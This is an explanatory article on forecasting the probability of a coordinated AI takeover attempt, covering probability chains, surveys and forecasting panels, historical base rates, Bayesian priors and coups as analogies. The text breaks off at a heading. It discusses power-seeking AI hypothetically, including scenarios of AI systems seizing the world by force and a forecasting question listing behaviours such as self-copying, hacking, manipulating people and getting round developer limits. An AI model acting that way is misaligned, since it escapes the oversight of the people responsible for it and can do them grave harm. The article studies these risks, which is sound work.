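# Estimating the Probability of a Coordinated AI Takeover Attempt

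## What exactly is being estimated?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world and humans can no longer take it back. Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have put the probability of this or a similar event at anywhere from a fraction of 1% to above 90%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

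The narrower event here is a coordinated takeover attempt, in which several AI systems, or several running copies of one system, knowingly act together to take decisive control from humans. A single system acting alone doesn't count, however dangerous it is, and neither do multiple systems that each try to seize power without knowing about the others. An attempt counts even if engineers shut it down within hours and nobody dies.

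### The chain of events

A takeover attempt is the middle step in a sequence. First, someone has to build AI systems that are capable enough to threaten human control and misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Then at least one of those systems has to try to take control, and for a coordinated attempt, several have to try together. If the attempt succeeds, the result is a takeover, which may or may not cause mass death or extinction.

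The step from "misaligned" to "tries to take control" is less automatic than it sounds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the usual argument. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; and some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans "in high-impact ways". The support for that last claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to want it. The paper's challenge is that this is a point about what would help a goal come true, and the argument needs a point about what agents will actually do. (Bribing the referee would help most football teams win. Most don't try it.)

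*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the same step as a conditional that a person can reject: if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) arrives and is misaligned, a takeover catastrophe is likely. Rejecting it means holding that misaligned AGI probably won't seek excessive power. One reason to think so is that a system may gain more from specialising in its particular job than from a general strategy like gathering power. The paper counters that avoiding destruction, or a change to one's goals, is useful for a great many goals and need not take much effort, and that for open-ended goals a lot of power looks better than a moderate amount. But it concludes only that this argument deserves to be taken seriously, and perhaps given considerable credence. Someone can therefore be sure that misaligned systems are coming and still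 assign a low probability to a takeover attempt.

In symbols, let M be the existence of capable misaligned systems, A an attempt by any of them, and C a coordinated attempt. With the upright bar read as "given", the chain is:

P(C) = P(M) × P(A | M) × P(C | A)

P(successful coordinated attempt) = P(C) × P(success | C)

No factor can exceed 1, so the probabilities can't increase from left to right, and a figure for a later link is a poor guide to an earlier one. Suppose someone gives 2% for a successful coordinated takeover. They must put the probability of an attempt at about 2.2% if they think 90% of such attempts would succeed, but at 20% if they think only 10% would. A takeover figure that covers both lone systems and groups gives a minimum probability for an attempt of some kind, but not for a coordinated one.

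The final link, from takeover to mass death, is looser still, because mass death isn't nested within takeover. A failed attempt could kill many people, and a successful one could kill few. Catastrophe could also occur without an attempt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the example of "gradual disempowerment", described by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in which several parts of society each drift away from human influence.

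One set of forecasts shows how steeply the probabilities can fall along the chain. A group of superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions) gave probabilities for the six premises of the power-seeking argument in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, their medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned, power-seeking systems will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The implied chance of full human disempowerment is about 0.5%, and that of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is about 0.2%. The first figure is about fifty times the last, so quoting only the 0.2% would make the forecasters seem much less concerned about power-seeking AI than they are.

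Most of the figures in circulation, like the 0.2% one, describe the end of the chain. They are popularly called "p(doom)", but the meaning of that term varies. *The three main doctrines* introduces Wikipedia's list of such figures as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, while its footnote gives Wikipedia's definition, which includes any existentially catastrophic outcome of AI. The same work quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. His figure combines the risk of the model itself going wrong with the risk of something going wrong in how people, organisations or states use it, so it doesn't estimate the probability of a takeover, let alone of an attempt.

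### What kind of number this is

Each of these probabilities is a degree of belief, meaning a person's confidence on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). A person who says 10% should find the event about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. A weather service can check how often it rained on the days when it forecast 30%, but there are no past worlds with advanced AI to count. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either of them making a mistake in arithmetic. But neither can consistently give 5% for an attempt and 8% for a takeover, since every takeover is an attempt that worked.

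A conditional probability is a degree of belief on a supposition. The rule for it is:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(Y)

An unconditional probability has no such "if", and dropping the "if" from a conditional estimate can greatly change the claim. Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools its users' predictions, has a question in its *Ragnarök Question Series* about whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. In December 2024 the pooled answer from 230 forecasters was 57%, which is not an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

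Every forecast of this sort also needs an end date. If the chance of some event were a steady 0.5% a year, it would come to about 5% over ten years and about 31% between now and 2100. Forecasts with the same probability can cover different periods and so express different beliefs. In October 2025, two Metaculus questions both stood at 2%. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), with 76 forecasters, set a fixed date and required AI to be the cause. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), with 142 forecasters, counted from the arrival of AGI.

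Beliefs should also move when evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability assigned to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability assigned after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

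Suppose a friend is due at a restaurant at eight, and beforehand you'd give a 10% chance that she has forgotten. That makes the prior odds 1 to 9. At twenty past eight she isn't there. She would certainly be absent if she had forgotten, and she would be this late about one time in six if she had remembered. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, the posterior odds are 6 to 9, and the chance that she forgot is now 40%. If she almost never forgets, and you started at 1%, the same evidence raises the chance to only about 6%. The gap between 40% and 6% comes from the different starting estimates. Where people lack a shared record from which to choose a starting estimate, as with AI takeover, such a gap can be very hard to close.

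### A worked confusion

In 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting group that recruits people with strong track records, published forecasts from eleven of its members on several questions about AI. Two widely cited results were a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070, and a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100.

The 25% for takeover can't be compared directly with the 38% for total risk from AI, because the 38% is conditional on AGI arriving and the 25% is not. A forum post divided the first by the second and concluded that takeover makes up roughly two-thirds of the total risk. A commenter pointed out the error, and the poster accepted the correction. The 25% already accounts for the chance that the technology never arrives, so it first has to be converted to a similar conditional estimate. The group had also given 81% for transformative AI (AI that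 reshapes the economy on something like the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2100. Dividing 25% by 81% gives a 31% chance of takeover if the technology arrives, which is about 82% of the 38%.

The correction is in the right direction, but the 82% is less reliable than it looks. It combines an 81% forecast for transformative AI by 2100 with a 38% forecast conditional on AGI by 2070, which is a different threshold and an earlier date. Samotsvety also gave a 73% chance of AGI by 2100. Dividing by that instead of the 81% gives 34% for takeover and a share of 90%. The group published separate figures for the five forecasters who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined. They gave 14% for takeover, 86% for transformative AI and 23% for catastrophe given AGI, and the original calculation with these figures gives a share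 of 71%. The 25% is also not strictly unconditional, because the question included the phrase "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", where APS is Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness.

Samotsvety's individual 2022 forecasts of AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. To pool the answers to each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest, which is a reasonable method. Most of the forecasters knew Carlsmith's report, and about five had some expertise in AI. They estimated the probability of a successful takeover, and the group published no figure for an attempt or for AI systems acting together.

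### How much hangs on the definition of the outcome

Even when two people use the same conditions, they can mean different things by "catastrophe". *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together worried and sceptical forecasters, strictly defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below a trillion dollars a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

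In a forum discussion of the study, one commenter said its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI takeover. They expected the economy to boom under AI control, and whoever held power to keep some humans around. In one of their scenarios, AI systems seize the world by force and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but leave the survivors a small share of the resources, which is still enough to live well. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully, and end up owning nearly everything without killing anyone. Humans lose control of the future in both scenarios, but neither meets the study's definition.

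If that commenter gave 10% under the study's wording, they would give about 40% for AI takeover catastrophe as they understood the term, without changing their beliefs about the world.

The study's team wanted a broader definition but gave it up because they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether something like an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred, and because their worried advisers thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk. Giving up breadth is reasonable for a forecasting question, because somebody has to be able to settle it. The commenter suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This is closer to what "takeover" means but would be harder to judge.

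### A question about behaviour

Few forecasting questions are about what AI systems do rather than how many people die. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected 265 longer-range AI questions, nearly all from Metaculus and the play-money prediction market Manifold, and found only two about power-seeking or deceptive behaviour. They wrote one themselves based on an interview with an expert, and it later appeared on both sites as part of Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* series (2024).

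The Metaculus question is *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* In October 2024, 12 forecasters gave a pooled forecast of 70%. On Manifold, the same question was at 66% in May 2025, with about eight traders. Both groups are small, and the Metaculus forecast is two years old.

The question resolves "yes" only if developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it shows at least one of the listed behaviours. These include taking a large amount of computing power on its own initiative, opening a bank account, manipulating people into acting for it, copying itself, getting round its developers' limits, hacking, and interfering with weapons. Much less than a takeover attempt would qualify, since one system is enough and it needn't seek anything like decisive control. But someone has to notice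 the behaviour and respond to it, so a system that hoarded resources undetected would not count.

McCaslin and colleagues had also put the question to two small groups. Eight sceptical superforecasters gave an average of 38% for such a shutdown by 2050, and 0.25% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. Among experts worried about AI, the five who answered the shutdown question averaged 54%, and the expert group as a whole gave 16.8% for extinction. The samples are too small for the decimals to mean much, but the experts' estimate was less than one and a half times the superforecasters' for the behaviour and almost seventy times theirs for extinction. When the superforecasters supposed that the shutdown had happened, they raised their estimate of extinction by a factor of 2.4 on average, which would still leave it below 1%.

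## What do historical base rates say?

A forecaster can't look up how often AI systems have tried to take control from humans, but can start from the most similar cases. A base rate is how often an event has happened within a set of cases the forecaster picks, called the reference class. For example, someone planning a kitchen renovation can ask how long their neighbours' renovations took before thinking about their own kitchen. For AI takeover, it is much less clear which cases are comparable.

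Zach Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier effort to collect base rates for the risk from superhuman AGI when he wrote *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He looked at human extinction and at what he called takeover, the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would end up controlling. Both are end results rather than takeover attempts. He described the work as rough and non-academic, and offered its figures as priors for others to adjust.

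### Six kinds of comparable case

He gave the most weight to the class of cases in which a species arrives that is much more capable than the ones already there. About 50% of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out in the millennia after humans arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera, the next grouping up from species. The other great apes also use tools, but as far as he could tell they have never driven another species extinct. So he also divided the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and by 450, the number of primate species, which gives 0.11%. He added a projection for mammals now under threat (about 16% of species gone within a century) and data on mammals that people had introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores didn't raise it.

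This comparison already shapes how people think about AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. A better reason to take the comparison seriously is that if intelligence generally tends to produce power-seeking, as instrumental convergence implies, animals should show it too. But species die out from disease, hunting and over-harvesting, which may have no counterpart with AI. Humans also get to design AGI, while mammoths had no such influence over humans.

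In a forum discussion of the study, one commenter suggested that other human species would be a closer match than mammoths. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about eighteen species in the genus *Homo* had gone extinct because of ours, or around 6%, but he left out this reference class because the evidence was so unclear.

His next class was other things that people have argued could wipe out humanity, including asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and biological attacks. The highest estimate over fifty years is 0.056%, from a model that extrapolates the death tolls of bioterrorism up to 8 billion. To an educated reader new to all of these threats, the case for AGI might look much like the case for the others, and killing every human is difficult by any means. However, he thought the class's figures were too low because an AI system with goals might try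 to kill people, unlike an asteroid. They could also be too high, because he included only threats with some empirical support, and the case for AI extinction has less.

Governments and corporations pool the minds of many people, so in a loose sense they are already superhuman. Here he measured only the resources they control. For example, US government spending came to 43.7% of GDP, and governments held 9.4% of global assets. The highest figure was the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state. He then halved each figure because he gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would gain ground only at the pace of human history, which would mean almost no gain in fifty years. That left a range of 4.7% to 50%. The weakness is that it's hard to separate an organisation's resources from those of its members, who often hand theirs over willingly.

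The most natural reference class for AGI is past inventions. One researcher went through a list of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None did, so he used a formula for events that have never happened, which put the chance of such an invention causing that outcome at 0.61% to 6.33%. He estimated the chance that a major invention transforms society, which has happened before, at 1.25% to 17.8%. Both ranges depend on his sense of which inventions would have looked threatening or important at the time.

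He also used a public database of AI incidents, no more than a few dozen of which had involved deaths. To estimate the annual chance of an incident killing 8 billion people, he fitted several standard statistical curves to the death counts and extrapolated. None passed a test of fit. The normal and lognormal curves gave an annual chance of zero, and every non-zero figure came from the Pareto curve, which allows for far more extreme events. He considered this class uninformative about extinction, although future AI systems will surely resemble current ones more than they resemble asteroids. Past incidents will also understate the danger if AI systems keep getting more powerful, and his data stop well before the incidents of 2026.

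The last comparison is with faulty products in the United States. Car models had a 58.5% chance of a recall within fifty years of production, and 1.35% of new drugs left the market over a safety problem. He estimated the chance of dying from a defect in meat at about 1 in 5 billion. The data are easy to find, but there is no obvious way to decide which car defect corresponds to an AI catastrophe. A society that cares more about safety will also recall more cars.

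These are his fifty-year figures for extinction:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI incidents | 0 | 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
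| All classes combined | | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

Some of the numbers contain errors. The geometric mean for AI incidents is higher than the highest estimate in its class, which is impossible for an average. The fifty-year figure of 0.104% seems to be the ten-year figure repeated, since fifty years at his highest annual rate would come to about 0.52%. For newly dominant species, the body of his document gives means of 8.24% and 0.907%, but the summary gives 6.69% and 0.524%.

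Overall, he put the prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03% to 4%. His fifty-year figures start when superhuman AGI arrives, so they apply to 2070 only if it arrives almost immediately. The figure for 2070 would be lower for anyone who expects it later or doubts that it will arrive at all.

### Two averages, two answers

The two figures in "0.03% to 4%" come from different ways of averaging and are not a margin of error. The lower is a geometric mean and the higher is an arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is about 13 times the geometric mean for newly dominant species, and more than 100 times the geometric mean for all the classes combined.

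Suppose, for example, that three reference classes suggest probabilities of 50%, 1% and 0.01%. Their arithmetic mean is 17%. Freitas-Groff calculated the geometric mean using odds, as Samotsvety did when it pooled its forecasts. The odds here are 1 to 1, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9,999, and the cube root of their product corresponds to a probability of about 1%. If the smallest estimate were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would still be 17%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.2%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest value in the class.

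The right average depends on what the numbers represent. If they are noisy estimates of the same quantity, the geometric mean is sensible because it keeps one extreme estimate from dominating. But the reference classes look more like competing views about what AI resembles. If so, the rules of probability call for an arithmetic mean, with each class weighted by one's confidence that it is the right comparison. Someone who is 10% confident that AGI will be to humans what humans were to the megafauna, and who accepts the 50% figure, gets 5% from that class alone.

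His takeover range, from 5% to 60% with a mean of about 16% to 26%, is mostly a share of resources, though it is easy to misread as the probability of a takeover. It draws on government spending and on forecasts of how much of the economy AI could automate, so a world in which AI did most of the work under human direction would score highly. He said in the forum discussion that the figure doesn't exclude human autonomy. The 26% also looks like a mistake. Combining his four class figures by the equally weighted geometric mean of odds gives about 5%, and he gave the most weight to newly dominant species, which have by far the lowest figure of the four.

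### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

Past inventions have caused no extinctions, but a base rate of zero is too confident an estimate, because an event with a 1% chance on each trial will fail to appear in fifty trials about 60% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a longer example: an event with a 0.5% chance on each trial will fail to appear in a thousand trials about 0.7% of the time.

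Classical statistics gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not been observed. If p is the chance per trial, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) calls the rule of three. For fifty trials, the limit is about 6%. This method needs no prior, but it shows only that rates above 6% fit the record badly, not where the true rate is between 0 and 6%.

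Getting a single number takes a prior for p. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, in which the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The forecaster picks a and b. Roughly speaking, they work like an imaginary record of a events and b non-events from before the real record began. The mean of the distribution is a/(a + b). After n trials with no events, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives:

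p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, so the new mean is:

a/(a + b + n)

With a uniform prior, where a and b are both 1 and every value of p is equally plausible, this becomes 1/(n + 2). It is one form of Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician who applied it to the chance of the sun rising tomorrow. Freitas-Groff used a standard alternative called the Jeffreys prior, in which a and b are both 0.5. That puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and gives 1/(2 + 2n). A person who considers the event improbable from the outset might choose a = 0.01 and b = 1. Here is what each prior gives for fifty trials without an event:

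| Prior | Estimate before any trials | Estimate after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.0% |
| Sceptical, Beta(0.01, 1) | 1.0% | 0.02% |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of about 100, and more trials won't bring them together. After 5,000 trials with no event they would be 0.02% and 0.0002%. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) writes the rule of succession in a form that makes the reason clear. For y events in n trials, the estimate is:

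2/(n + 2) × 1/2 + n/(n + 2) × y/n

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean, 1/2, and the observed frequency, y/n. When y is zero, the second term is zero, so the estimate is the prior mean shrunk by an amount that depends on the number of trials.

### Why the record can't settle the prior

Fifty trials without an event count against the uniform prior, but they don't show which prior is best. The chance of such a run was only 1 in 51 under the uniform prior, compared with about 96% under the sceptical prior. But any prior with nearly all its weight close to zero makes such a run likely. Under a fourth prior, Beta(1, 100), which also starts with a mean of 1%, the chance is 67%, so the record favours the sceptical prior over it by a ratio of only 1.4. Yet after fifty trials the estimate from the fourth prior is 0.66%, more than thirty times the sceptical one. To choose between them,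 a forecaster would need to start with a view about which prior is more reasonable, which the fifty trials can't supply.

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general problem, which it takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. If two hypotheses guarantee the same evidence, seeing that evidence can make both more probable but can't change the ratio of their probabilities. One of the paper's examples compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are all white". An observer who never leaves Raleigh can't learn which is true by counting white swans. The same problem applies today to "AI systems never try to take over" and "AI systems try to take over only once they are capable enough to succeed", because both predict that weak systems will make no attempt.

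Another choice is whether to allow for the possibility that the event never happens. A Beta prior gives no weight to p being exactly zero. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting half of the prior on exactly zero and spreading the other half evenly. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the chance of an exception after n trials without one then shrinks in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. The exact formula is 1/(n + 2)², which for fifty trials gives about 0.04%, compared with 1.9% under the uniform prior alone. Giving even odds to the event never happening therefore cuts the estimate by a factor of 52 without any new evidence.

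### What counts as a trial

The result of the same formula also depends heavily on n, the number of inventions counted. Freitas-Groff got a 5% chance of extinction within fifty years when he grouped the threatening inventions into distinct categories, and 0.6% when he counted them one by one. Under the formula 1/(2 + 2n), those figures imply counts of about 9 and 81. We can't tell from the history of technology whether to count the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as one trial or two.

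For AI systems, a trial could be a year, a new model or a single conversation. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials, after n trials with none, is m/(n + m + 1). If each year is a trial, ten years without a takeover attempt would give a 48% chance of one in the next ten. Counting conversations instead would give 50% if people had as many in the next ten years as in the last ten, but about 91% if they had ten times as many. These estimates are much too high to take at face value, which shows that the uniform prior is a strong assumption.

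The trials also have to be alike. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats a well-known example in which the rule of succession, applied to years of life, absurdly gives a child an 11 in 12 chance of surviving another year and an 80-year-old man an 81 in 82 chance. The rule ignores ageing and treats each year as independent of the last. The same problem arises with AI, because a year with a system that couldn't have threatened anyone is weak evidence about a year with a system that could.

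### Who is left to keep the record

Anyone who counts past human extinctions will find zero, because an extinction would have left nobody to count it. This observation selection effect doesn't apply to car recalls. On its strictest reading, any observer is certain to find no past extinctions, whatever the risk was, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record doesn't change the prior. With the uniform prior, the estimate after fifty inventions without an extinction would then still be 50%, not 1.9%.

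Few people would go that far, because it also means that a person who has survived fifty rounds of Russian roulette can't conclude that the gun was probably empty. Freitas-Groff makes the more limited point that observers will tend to find themselves in worlds where natural risks, which have had a very long time to act, are low compared with recent man-made ones. A low rate of extinction from asteroids may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a new technology. He thinks the effect is weaker for biological weapons, nuclear war and other man-made threats, which haven't existed long enough to filter out many observers.

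This problem applies much less to takeover attempts, because a failed attempt would leave many witnesses, as would a successful one that spared most people. The absence of recorded attempts is therefore evidence about the systems that have existed so far, though a quiet attempt might have gone unnoticed.

### Coups as a model for attempts

None of the six classes counts attempts, and there is no good record of attempts by non-human agents. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports that there are too few relevant historical examples to say how often to expect attacks from AI systems. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects analogies, pairing thirteen risks from superintelligent AI with historical cases in which a similar pattern caused serious harm. Cases chosen because harm followed can show that something is possible, but they can't give a rate, because nobody has counted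 the similar cases that ended well.

Human coups are the nearest thing to a proper historical record. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. In both, an established system quickly loses control to a powerful group with its own aims, and the loss is hard to prevent or reverse. The paper notes that humans carried out the whole coup, but describes it as conceivable that an AI agent could organise something similar by remote coordination. Coups are also usually coordinated, which makes them a closer match than asteroid impacts or invasive rats.

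The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a dataset from the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts, and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is about 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who maintain another dataset, count only overt and illegal attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the executive. An analysis of their data, *Coups and regimes*, found 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded.

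If AI takeover attempts succeeded as often as coups, an attempt would be about twice as likely as a takeover. There are good reasons not to rely on this estimate. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is a much lower bar than humans never regaining control. The average also covers countries with very different success rates. Haiti and Venezuela each had 13 attempts, but nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela. Plotters also choose when to act, so the success rate applies to attempts that somebody thought were worth making.

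The rate of attempts is even harder to apply to AI. The 491 attempts since 1950 are spread over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4% a year for each country. At that rate, a country would have an 87% chance of at least one attempt in fifty years. Several attempts occur worldwide in an average year, but the chance that any one army officer makes one is tiny. An AI system might correspond to the officer, the army or the country, and the base rate ranges from almost nothing to near certainty depending on which is chosen.

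Coup plotters also begin with advantages that AI systems may lack. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that most coups are led by soldiers, who already have weapons and a chain of command. On the other hand, Forethought's report on people using AI to seize power, *AI-Enabled Coups*, points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing the report, describes the threat models for such a coup and for AI takeover as fairly similar. The similarity helps with imagining how a takeover attempt might go, but it doesn't help estimate a base rate.

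### Are rough base rates better than none?

Freitas-Groff begins his defence of the exercise with research on forecasting. He cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current case. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust. People are bad at judging very small probabilities, and a base rate gives them a starting point other than a gut feeling.

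There are many reference classes to choose from, but some are more plausible than others, and a person can at least see which ones a given estimate requires. This partly answers the usual complaint that base-rate arguments end in "reference-class tennis", where each side keeps citing the comparison it prefers. For example, only the extinction of the megafauna, with no adjustment for other apes or primates, puts the probability of extinction in the middle or high double digits, in percent. Someone who gives 60% therefore has to explain why AI is like early humans and unlike nearly everything else on the list, or offer an argument that doesn't use base rates. Someone who gives one in a billion has a similar problem.

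A deeper objection is that superhuman AI is too unlike every reference class for base rates to help. The research cited in favor of base rates comes from subjects where forecasters could check their results, and the advantage may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has also complained that people bring up base rates to end a conversation about the details. The objection is strong against the narrow ranges. Asteroids have no goals and past inventions did not act on their own initiative, so a low rate among them is weak evidence about systems that might have goals and act on them.

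But being unlike the past doesn't by itself make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who rejects asteroids and inventions as too different from AI has to ask whether the megafauna are any more similar. Rejecting all six classes removes the evidence for a high probability as well as the evidence for a low one, leaving a prior that the person has to defend with arguments about AI in particular. Freitas-Groff meant his figures as a starting point for those arguments, and in the forum discussion he said that his final probabilities were all higher than the priors in his study.

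## How do surveys and forecasting panels produce their numbers?

Most people who quote a probability of AI catastrophe are repeating estimates given by a group of researchers or forecasters, not figures derived from past cases. An elicitation is a procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Many of the figures in circulation come from four kinds of elicitation: one-off surveys, forecasting tournaments, standing panels that answer new questions every month or so, and Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds. More recently, researchers have also collected forecasts from AI systems.

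In the exercises below, participants answered questions about extinction, disempowerment, mass death or other large harms from AI, but none about a takeover attempt, coordinated or not. People could cause these harms by misusing AI, without any AI system trying to take control, so the results don't set even a minimum for the probability of an attempt.

### One-off surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues. Respondents often received randomly assigned versions of a question, so that the survey could measure how much the wording affected their answers.

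The most quoted question, which set no end date, asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that adapted the question, 1,321 of the researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a few very high answers raise it without changing the median. For example, answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% have the same median and mean as the survey. Either figure is a fair summary of the replies, but neither describes a view that most of the researchers share.

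AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026) reported. A small change in answers can double the median because people tend to choose round numbers. If hardly anyone picks a figure between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group says 10% or more. The share answering 10% or more was 51% across the three versions of the question in 2024. In 2023 it ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version, so at least one version already had a median of 10%, according to figures in a passage of the paper that appears in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

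The same passage compares these answers with answers to a question that didn't single out extinction. That question was about how good or bad it would be for humans if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In response, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, though the two milestones sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. The answer format also mattered, as people who chose a year for a given probability put the first milestone 17 years away, while people who chose a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. If phrasing can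 shift a group's arrival dates for such machines by decades, its answers about what happens afterwards are unlikely to be very firm.

Changing how the question was asked had an even larger effect on members of the public. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5% when they were asked for a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given different examples of probabilities.

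A survey's result also depends on who replies. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (about 10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. If the researchers who didn't reply were half as likely as the others to say 10% or more, the share for everyone invited would be about 28% instead of 51%, and the median would be below 10%. Nobody knows whether those who didn't reply think differently. People who worry about AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about its future. The sample also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues, and their absence could push the result either way.

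The 2026 study that adapted the question shows how strong self-selection can be. The researchers polled the audience of a public event at Harvard about AI risk, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%. They list possible reasons for the high average besides the audience's interest in the topic, including a small change to the wording, the use of ranges instead of a free answer, and two more years of AI progress.

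Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to framing a survey around extinction. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. That result is compatible with the extinction estimates, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. But her team cautions that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

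### Tournaments

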